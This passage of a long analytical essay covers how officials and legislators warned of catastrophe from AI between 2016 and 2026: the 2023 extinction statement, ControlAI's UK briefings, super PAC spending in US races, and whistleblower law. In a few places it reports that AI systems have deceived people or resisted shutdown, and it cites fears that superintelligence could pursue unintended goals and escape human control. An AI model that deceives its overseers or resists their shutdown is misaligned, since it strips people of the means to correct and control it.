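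Scenario exercises let officials discuss the worst case without first agreeing on its probability. For *Gaming Overshoot*, Laybourn, Cox and colleagues (2026) ran several with security experts, policymakers and humanitarian workers, presenting a plausible worst case for the AMOC as a "what-if". Participants found many measures that would be worth taking whatever happened to the AMOC, but struggled to think of any large enough to prevent a shutdown. It was also unclear which institution would be responsible for a threat on this scale. Laybourn and colleagues expected extreme cold to confuse people who had learned to associate climate change with heat, so an official who warned of severe cold in Europe would first have to explain how warming could cause it.

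## 2016 to 2026: ministers and legislators who spoke of catastrophe from AI

A politician who warns that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity has less evidence to cite than oceanographers who worry about the Atlantic, who have a physical theory and two decades of measurements. The politician can mainly cite cases in which AI systems deceived people or resisted being shut down, and the fears of those who build them. Their main fear is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, might pursue goals nobody gave it and that nobody could then stop it. In an assessment posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author found only one sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement about this danger by December 2024, the US congressman Ted Lieu.

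### The sentence of 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roginsky (2026), in *AI Might Kill Us All. Trump Is Grifting Off that Bet*, counted more than 700 signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

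The signatories gave no probability, no date and no account of how extinction would happen, so a decade without catastrophe could not prove them wrong. But like the health officials of 1976, they had no estimate to lower if the evidence changed. They also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war by the size of the possible harm, not its likelihood. If Sandman is right that frightened people hear only the size, many readers will have missed that distinction.

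Some prominent people have since estimated the risk from AI, though not always the risk of the same event. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something well short of extinction. Roginsky also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which nearly half of those who expected broadly good outcomes gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

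For politicians, the sentence has mainly been useful as institutional cover. Leticia García Martínez is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. She says that if she tells a member of parliament that AI could cause extinction, the member asks how, and she lacks the standing to make her answer convincing. If she hands over the 2023 sentence and its list of signatories, the claim comes from them instead of her. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members scan the names and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is there.

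Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, also relied on experts for cover when he spoke at the Munich Security Conference in 2025. He cited a report led by Bengio, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people misusing them. He then said himself that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic. It must be avoided at all costs". This was a careful acknowledgement, since he did not say that anyone would lose control or how likely that was. He was still in his post that May, when García Martínez was using his words to persuade other politicians.

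Elsewhere the official tone was moving the other way. President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he told federal agencies to dismantle the remaining policies his administration considered barriers to AI development. Britain declined to support the declaration from that year's international AI summit in Paris.

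### A hundred signatures with "extinction" above them

ControlAI set out to find out how many British politicians would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialised AI, for example in medicine, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also asks Britain to keep a promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Almost all the figures that follow come from the campaign's own staff or people close to it.

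When García Martínez and her colleagues showed this text to staffers and MPs, all of them predicted that nobody would sign anything with "extinction" in it. She admits that at times she believed them. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. Of these, 42% were with MPs, 35% with members of the House of Lords and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By the end of that period, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

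She counted signatures instead of trusting compliments, because politicians seldom tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. By May 2025 about one in three of the politicians she had briefed had signed. A year later the campaign put its success rate at 48.5%, excluding anyone who had supported it before the meeting. These rates cover only people who agreed to a meeting, so they can't be applied to parliament as a whole.

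By 5 May 2026 the text had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures. The Westminster group was split almost equally between the two houses, so it included about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. That is a small share, but the advisers had said nobody would sign. They had misjudged their own employers, much as legislators in the United States misjudge what voters think about disaster preparedness.

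Lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, gained 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI gained about 94 a year. But the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months, against ControlAI's 46 in sixteen. The People's Pledge had far more early support, since 61% of the public backed a referendum in polling before the campaign launched, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The assessment calls for some caution because its writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft.

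The opening sentence about extinction may be the safest part of the text to sign, because it accurately reports what other people have said. The text also predicts, without a "could" or "might", that superintelligent systems "would compromise" security, and a signatory would find that harder to defend in an interview. Yet the people who advised ControlAI objected to the frightening word "extinction" rather than the overconfident "would".

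### What a signature cost

Neither García Martínez nor lgonza names a signatory who lost a post, a vote or a friend over the statement. This is weak evidence, because a campaign has little reason to publicise such cases. But if signing had done serious harm, recruitment would have become harder as the list grew, and it became easier. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. Growth was steady up to 40 or 50 supporters and then accelerated, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

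Each new signatory makes the others less conspicuous. If a hostile newspaper picks one signatory at random to ridicule, each has a 10% chance of being chosen when there are ten and a 1% chance when there are 100. Some signatories also risk less than others. Members of the House of Lords, who make up about half of the Westminster signatories, never face voters. American politicians had more to fear, because technology companies and investors were putting up to $200 million into super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, to unseat politicians who did too little for AI.

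The accounts name no serving minister among the signatories, and ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers. Public registers show about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. Ministers could hardly have signed in any case, because they must defend the government's position and signing would have meant complaining, in effect, that the government had not kept a promise. Kyle's speech in Munich shows that a minister could describe the danger in terms almost as strong without committing the government to a law.

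Extinction also changes an official's incentives in a way no smaller disaster does, because nobody would be left to vindicate an official who warned of it or blame one who kept quiet. With the terms for vindication and blame set to zero in the earlier illustration, the official loses 0.995 by warning and nothing by staying silent. Even if extinction were more likely, a self-interested official would have no reason to warn of it unless doing so brought some benefit beforehand. Such benefits do exist, including attention, the approval of worried constituents and a clear conscience. A serious accident that most people survived would restore the usual incentives, because the survivors would remember who had warned them.

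### The alarm of September 2026

Company employees, not officials, suddenly drew public attention to the risk of catastrophe from AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, backed him publicly. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

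Axios noted that researchers may use a figure like 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty, though nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Still, people can work out what a number implies, which they could not do with the bare sentence of 2023. Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance is about 1% a year. Even if Hubinger were exactly right, there would be a 90% chance of no extinction within ten years, so humanity's survival to 2027 would not show that the estimate was a false alarm.

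Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited fellow senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Other American lawmakers and the European Union called for limits in the same week (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). But Trump told reporters that he had no concerns about extinction, and by 14 September he was calling the experts' warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Hill, 2026, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*). Hallas (2026) described Trump as at odds with both industry leaders and Congress in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

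On 22 September he then told the United Nations that American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", and promised to encourage it instead of reining it in, as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Campaigners had used almost the same word for what they feared most, but he used it as praise. In October he called anyone who said "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, pointed out that the order on the new name binds only federal agencies, and that courts limit how far a president can pressure companies and the press.

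Senators and civil servants therefore ran different risks. Sanders could propose a ban in whatever words he liked and answer only to the voters of Vermont. Scientists in federal agencies had less freedom to speak than Nancy Messonnier had in February 2020, because they worked for a president who had called the warnings a conspiracy and had dictated what the subject should be called.

### The centre that lost its leaders

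The American officials best placed to give such a warning worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department that tests new AI models. Its director Collin Burns left in April 2026 after less than a week. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, the Washington Post's sources said the administration had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason.

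Burns's case is the closest on record to the removal of an official over AI risk, but the resemblance is weak because the report concerns his former employer, not anything he said about catastrophe. Anthropic is known for its warnings about AI, so the administration might have treated a job there as a sign of unwelcome opinions. But a government in dispute with a company has an obvious reason to keep that company's former staff out of a body that tests its products. There is no evidence either way for Fall.

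The centre has lost more than either man. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the administration had also asked staff to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. The White House did not list the centre among the agencies taking part in a programme it set up in July to coordinate the repair of security flaws.

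No one has shown that the administration did any of this to prevent a warning, but the effect resembles CDC's loss of its briefings in 2020. When staff publish nothing, the public gets no warning and can't tell whether they have found something alarming.

### Beijing's sentence and Trump's second thoughts

Chinese leader Xi Jinping urged Trump to accept safeguards and keep AI under human control during a visit to the White House on 24 September, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

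A much starker warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" as the looser "burst", which would make the sentence less dramatic.

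The writer had plenty of institutional protection. The essay opens with a speech Xi gave in July and draws on it for solutions, including greater awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable. The sentence on survival ends a passage on familiar dangers, including forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay uses it to argue for international cooperation and to criticize countries that impose unilateral export controls. The essay does not propose slowing AI down. It may express only the journal's view and not a change of policy, so it is better evidence of what a Chinese writer can safely publish than of what the government intends to do.

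Trump met Xi again on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen. The next day he announced that they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Scott Bessent, his Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting added little detail. Trump's position had changed greatly since the "sick conspiracy" of September, although his remark gave no probability and committed him to nothing specific. A president has no superior to contradict and can turn a warning into a joke about his own slogan. His remark may make it easier for his officials to raise the subject, but a joke at a press conference protects them much less than a published instruction would.

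### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Some MPs told García Martínez that company heads were exaggerating to attract investment. Critics said the same of Hubinger in September, when Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a value that could reach $2 trillion. Others called his post a communications disaster. Investors seem to me more likely to agree with the second group, since few companies would choose to tell prospective shareholders that they have no plan for controlling their product.

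García Martínez answers the MPs by pointing out that Bengio and Hinton have given the same warnings, and that Hinton left Google to speak freely. García Martínez adds that employees have criticised their companies in public, some at the risk of shares worth millions of dollars. These are good reasons to think that many of the warnings are sincere, but a company could still benefit from a sincere warning, for example if the resulting rules suit large firms better than small ones.

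Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, argues that the companies calling for a slower pace and the hardware makers rebutting them are all competing for the power to define what "safe" means, while the public has no say. Roginsky, a fierce critic of Trump, alleges that money explains Trump's opposition to regulation. If both sides stand to gain, listeners can't judge the warnings by asking who profits and have to look at the evidence.

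The charge gives officials a reason to choose carefully whom they cite. A politician who cites company heads gains authority from their expertise but also attracts the suspicion that surrounds them, and ControlAI's statement names them in its first sentence. Citing Hinton, or a report written for governments like the one Kyle used, would carry nearly as much authority and give critics less to attack.

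### Extinction, or power bills

Campaigners who agree about the danger are divided over whether officials and advocates should say "extinction" at all. Some would rather start with harms that people already recognise. Their best evidence is a randomised trial that Social Change Lab, a research group, ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act on each. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for regulation.

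Behaviour outside the trial is consistent with its findings. PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead.

The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although warnings had become more common. This does not show that the warnings caused the fall. A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and daily use of a mediocre chatbot could by itself make an AI takeover seem absurd. In the same research, 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, so people may still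 value control even if they worry less about losing it. The uproar of September 2026 may have raised concern again.

Advocates of speaking plainly about extinction can point to the signatures in Westminster. They can also cite an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi against the worry that such talk distracts people from present harms. Among 10,800 participants in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate problems. García Martínez argues that a politician who hears one message in private and a softer one in public will notice, and will stop believing the person who brought them.

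The two sides are partly answering different questions. Social Change Lab measured what would move the public to act, while ControlAI needed a few minutes of attention from one politician at a time and had a list of famous names to show them. Talk of extinction can therefore fail to mobilize the public and still be effective in a briefing. None of this research measured how voters judge a politician who uses the word "extinction", which is what matters most to an official.

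Starting with concrete harms has worked for other laws. The death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped build support for the Online Safety Act, which now covers much more than the content that first caused outrage. But a law about chatbots or electricity bills might not include any power to stop a model that has escaped control, and people who joined a campaign over their water supply may leave once the data centre goes elsewhere.

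García Martínez changed her briefings after a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now describes possible next steps much earlier.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel and ControlAI, which helped draft it, defined an emergency by concrete harms, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. They mentioned superintelligence in a separate duty on ministers to report on what might cause such an emergency. An MP could therefore vote for the power without taking a view on extinction. By early May the House of Commons had not considered the amendment.

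## 2024 to 2026: campaign money and the authors of AI safety laws

American legislators who turned the warning about extinction into bills faced richer opponents than the British politicians who signed ControlAI's statement, because AI companies can lose a great deal of money from a law but none from a statement. A governor vetoed one legislator's bill, an $8 million advertising campaign targeted another legislator, and the White House pressured a third, who belonged to the president's party. It is hard to show that any of them lost votes as a result.

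### Wiener and the California veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, describes it as the first state attempt to set rules for advanced AI. Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing that it was too broad and would stifle innovation.

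The veto does not seem to have harmed Wiener's career. In November 2026 he won the congressional seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up, even though she had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded while trailing 55.5% to 44.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

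Wiener's victory isn't evidence that voters reward such bills either. Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million of spending behind him and $5 million behind Chan. A candidate with that advantage could have won despite an unpopular bill. But the bill evidently hadn't ruined his career, which would have mattered to any colleague considering a similar one.

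### Why Leading the Future chose Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly and a former computer engineer, led the work on the state's RAISE Act. It requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks, which it defines as ones that could injure more than 50 people. Newsday (2026) gives AI causing a nuclear meltdown or engineering a new virus as examples. The act therefore writes a speculative catastrophic threat into law, but it doesn't forbid companies to build anything.

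In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million in initial funding. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million with his wife. They wanted light regulation and a single national standard, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua 2026). They modeled the network on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024.

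That November Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress, as he ran for an open Manhattan seat. The group said it would oppose any candidate who would "play political games with the future of American leadership" on AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It opposed the original RAISE Act and accepted a modified version that became law, but kept attacking Bores afterwards.

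The spending was probably meant to influence other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a warning to other politicians that they will become targets if they regulate AI without consulting the industry. Leading the Future eventually spent $8.1 million against Bores. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about twelve such campaigns, and Congress has 535 members, so the money can frighten many legislators only if they see what happens to the few it targets.

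### Eight million against, nineteen million for

Public First, a rival network formed to counter Leading the Future, wanted stronger safeguards and came to Bores's defence in February 2026. Published figures for the race differ, mostly because they cover different groups and dates.

There is little dispute that Leading the Future had spent $7.6 million against Bores some weeks before the June primary and $8.1 million by the end. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* put Public First's spending in his support at roughly $13 million. An analysis of federal filings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves $13.2 million for Public First. Other groups also backed Bores, and Rogelberg put the total for the super PACs that favour stricter AI rules at $19 million. Chris Larsen,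 a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. Only Sataua's figure for Public First, about $15 million, differs much from the others, and it may include some of the allied groups' money.

So Bores's defenders outspent his attackers by more than two to one. A super PAC may not coordinate with a candidate, so Bores could not control how they spent the money, and his opponents used their support against him. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, said in a debate that Bores was "in the pocket of big tech". NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) reported that Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, said he would be better at regulating AI because no big AI company was backing him.

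The accusation was partly unfair. Anthropic had given $20 million to a non-profit linked to Public First, but on condition that nobody spent it on elections. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said it had already raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million himself. As Gailmard and Patty's model predicts, voters who can't judge how dangerous AI is have reason to ask who profits from the warnings, and Bores's opponents gave them a memorable answer.

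### Bores, Lasher and the same act

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second in a field of five, and Schlossberg was a distant third. Someone skimming the results could conclude that Leading the Future had punished Bores for writing an AI safety law, and other legislators may have drawn that conclusion.

Bores's loss to Lasher is weak evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act, mainly because Lasher had co-sponsored it. Most of the votes went to these two supporters of the law, and if voters had disliked it, Lasher should have suffered too. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies he blamed for the spending that he would not take his cues from either of them.

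Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and both Nadler and the governor endorsed him. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million supporting him. Rogelberg wrote that people had expected Lasher to beat Bores.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for regulation, drew the opposite conclusion from the race. He told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. This is plausible, but Calvin is an ally of Bores, and little-known candidates often rise as an election approaches. Bores also had $19 million of advertising behind him, and nobody can separate its effect from that of the sympathy he gained as a victim.

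In a race this close, $8 million of hostile advertising could have been enough to defeat Bores. If he had never written the RAISE Act, he would have avoided those ads, but he would also have gone without the $19 million and the national attention, and he might well have finished further behind.

The case is better evidence of a penalty for writing a bill than for supporting one. Bores and Lasher both supported the act, but Leading the Future singled out Bores, who had led the work on it. A legislator who believes in the threat can reasonably conclude that co-sponsoring somebody else's bill is safer than writing one, but if every legislator reasoned this way, nobody would write the bills.

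The race also did not show what happens to a candidate who talks about catastrophe. Bores proposed taxing companies' use of AI, protecting children and requiring large companies to disclose more about their safety testing. When he explained why voters would care, he described a child becoming obsessed with a chatbot, which parents might already have seen at home. This gave his opponents little reason to ridicule him for predicting catastrophe.

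Both camps had trouble claiming the result. Before the vote Carson had said of Lasher, "He's very good on AI issues too", and "We win either way." Afterwards he called the defeat tactical and the campaign a strategic victory. That claim is weak evidence of success, since he had been ready to declare victory whatever the outcome. Kovacevich remarked that "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Leading the Future didn't celebrate. In its election-night statement, it did not name Bores and stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that the network could arguably have backed Bores, since Lasher might prove worse for the industry.

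### A Republican under pressure from his own party

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed a law that would make AI companies more open about their systems. Early in 2026 the White House pressed him to drop it as part of its campaign against state regulation of AI. For a Republican, this pressure could be more serious than an attack by a super PAC, because a president can turn the party's voters against a legislator in a primary, and Republicans dominate Utah.

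Fiefia criticised the AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors in his campaign for the state senate, and won in June, the same week Bores lost. He told Axios that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't".

Fiefia's case resembles Nancy Messonnier's, since in each the president's administration disliked what an official in its own camp was saying. But while the White House could take over Messonnier's briefings, it could not dismiss Fiefia, a state legislator who answered to voters in one part of Utah. His success shows that a Republican could defy the administration on AI and survive a primary. It doesn't show that opposing the White House is safe for Republicans generally, because a single state senate race may be decided by local matters, and Axios didn't report that Trump had campaigned against him.

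### Has anyone backed down?

Bores complained during the campaign that the spending would deter members of Congress and other state legislators from regulating AI. No legislator appears to have said publicly that they softened or dropped a bill because they feared such spending.

A politician who gave up a safety bill to protect a seat would be unlikely to admit it, and could instead cite the cost to business or the need for a national standard. The RAISE Act shows how hard it is to tell why a bill changed. Its supporters accepted changes before it became law, and Leading the Future stopped opposing it, but legislators also change bills because critics have a point or because a governor won't sign them otherwise. The best evidence that campaign money deters legislators would be a fall in the number of AI safety bills in states where super PACs were active, but nobody seems to have measured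 this.

Events after June suggest that the threat had weakened. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. Calvin said that the network had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. He had an interest in saying so, since legislators who believe him are more likely to support his bills, but the network's later conduct fits his description. Within days of the primary, it announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican candidate in Arizona, so it was still spending, but to support a candidate instead of attacking one.

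### The November 2026 elections

Estimates of what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections range from $72 million to $79 million. The higher figure covers 68 seats and comes from Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White. It counts the independent expenditures that super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission, according to White's publication, Citation Needed. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) cites $72.3 million from a rival tracker, which probably classes slightly different groups as AI groups. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million, or about 61%, from groups that want stricter rules, although much of the press coverage was about an industry trying to buy Congress.

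The race for Bores's seat accounted for roughly a third of the spending. Leading the Future became much more cautious afterwards. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. It ended the elections with just over $20 million. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

The table shows eight cases where one of the networks supported or opposed a candidate in a closely watched race. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and some include primary spending.

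| Race | Network | Bet | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | For Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Won |
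| Florida, 25th District | Public First | For Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |

The industry spent more in South Carolina than in any other competitive general election. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made the money an issue by calling her "Data Center Darline". One of the groups supporting Graham, Building the Future, existed to promote data centres. White put the South Carolina spending a little lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

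Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The table only partly supports this. Leading the Future won one of its four bets and Public First won two, a difference too small to mean much. Knowing only which party a bet favoured would have predicted seven of the eight results. Five of the six Republicans that either network supported lost, while the one Democrat won, and the one bet against a Republican succeeded.

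Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was speaking before the vote and, as a businessman unhappy with his colleagues' political spending, was not a neutral judge of it. Still, it is striking that the head of the company most closely linked to Leading the Future did not defend the results.

### Safe seats, a national swing and data centres

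Super PACs can report high success rates because they spend much of their money on candidates who are going to win anyway. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, and every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. These success rates are weak evidence of the power to reward or punish. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separates the races of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

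Spending in safe seats may still influence legislators in ways that election results wouldn't show. A legislator who would have won anyway may be grateful for the support, or may worry about whom the spenders will support next time.

The second difficulty is the national swing to the Democrats, who won control of Congress and, on the same night as the South Carolina Senate race, won those in Texas, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. Republican candidates without AI money lost too, so the money can't be the main reason Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost.

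Anger over data centres is the third, and the one most easily mistaken for support for AI safety. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. People who oppose a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills and water, and have no opinion about whether AI could escape human control. Opposing a data centre also did not guarantee that a candidate would win. In June, Utah legislator Karianne Lisonbee lost her challenge to Representative Blake Moore after making a proposed data centre, which he had not opposed, a central issue.

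Two polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Earlier in the year, Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue. Concern may have grown between the two polls, especially after the alarm of September. But the questions also differed. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, and voters can call something a major factor in their vote even if they would rank 28 other issues above it. Neither NBC nor Blue Rose asked how people judged a candidate who had warned of catastrophe.

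Some candidates who campaigned on AI regulation won. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who ran on regulating AI, unseated Evans in Colorado. Larsen's super PAC spent nearly $1 million supporting Rutinel in his primary, and Public First spent money against Evans. Gage reports that all 11 candidates opposed by two groups critical of the industry lost. These results could reflect voter support for strict rules, but they could equally reflect a good year for Democrats.

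The cryptocurrency industry's experience suggests that a super PAC may not be able to frighten legislators for long. After Brown lost his Senate seat in 2024, Fairshake took credit, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning, and he won. The national swing also helped him, so his win doesn't prove that the money had stopped working. Legislators had treated his 2024 defeat as a lesson about opposing the industry, but it too had other possible causes, including the Republican victory in that year's presidential election. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

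## Laws, mandates and standing bodies that protect officials who warn

American law offers some protection to officials whom a superior can dismiss, though no law could have spared Alex Bores an advertising campaign against him. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal agency may not punish employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The last category seems the most relevant to people who warn of disasters, but judges have interpreted "specific" in a way that gives warnings about remote threats the least protection, as Teresa Chambers discovered.

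### The dismissal of Teresa Chambers

In February 2002 Chambers became chief of the US Park Police, which guards monuments and patrols parks and parkways around Washington. The following year the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for the force. She told a Washington Post reporter that she had too few officers, and emailed a similar complaint to a staff member of the House subcommittee that handles the Interior Department's budget.

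The article appeared on 2 December 2003. That evening Chambers's supervisor, Donald Murphy, emailed her to forbid further interviews without clearance, according to *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the final ruling of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal civil servants' appeals. Three days later he put her on paid leave, and within two weeks he had proposed her dismissal on six charges. She lost her job in July 2004. The Interior Department cited insubordination and failure to follow the chain of command, the Associated Press (2011) reported.

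She had not meant to blow the whistle. A Washington Post column published after the ruling says she believed she was helping the department anticipate criticism, since she was largely confirming what a police union had already told the reporter.

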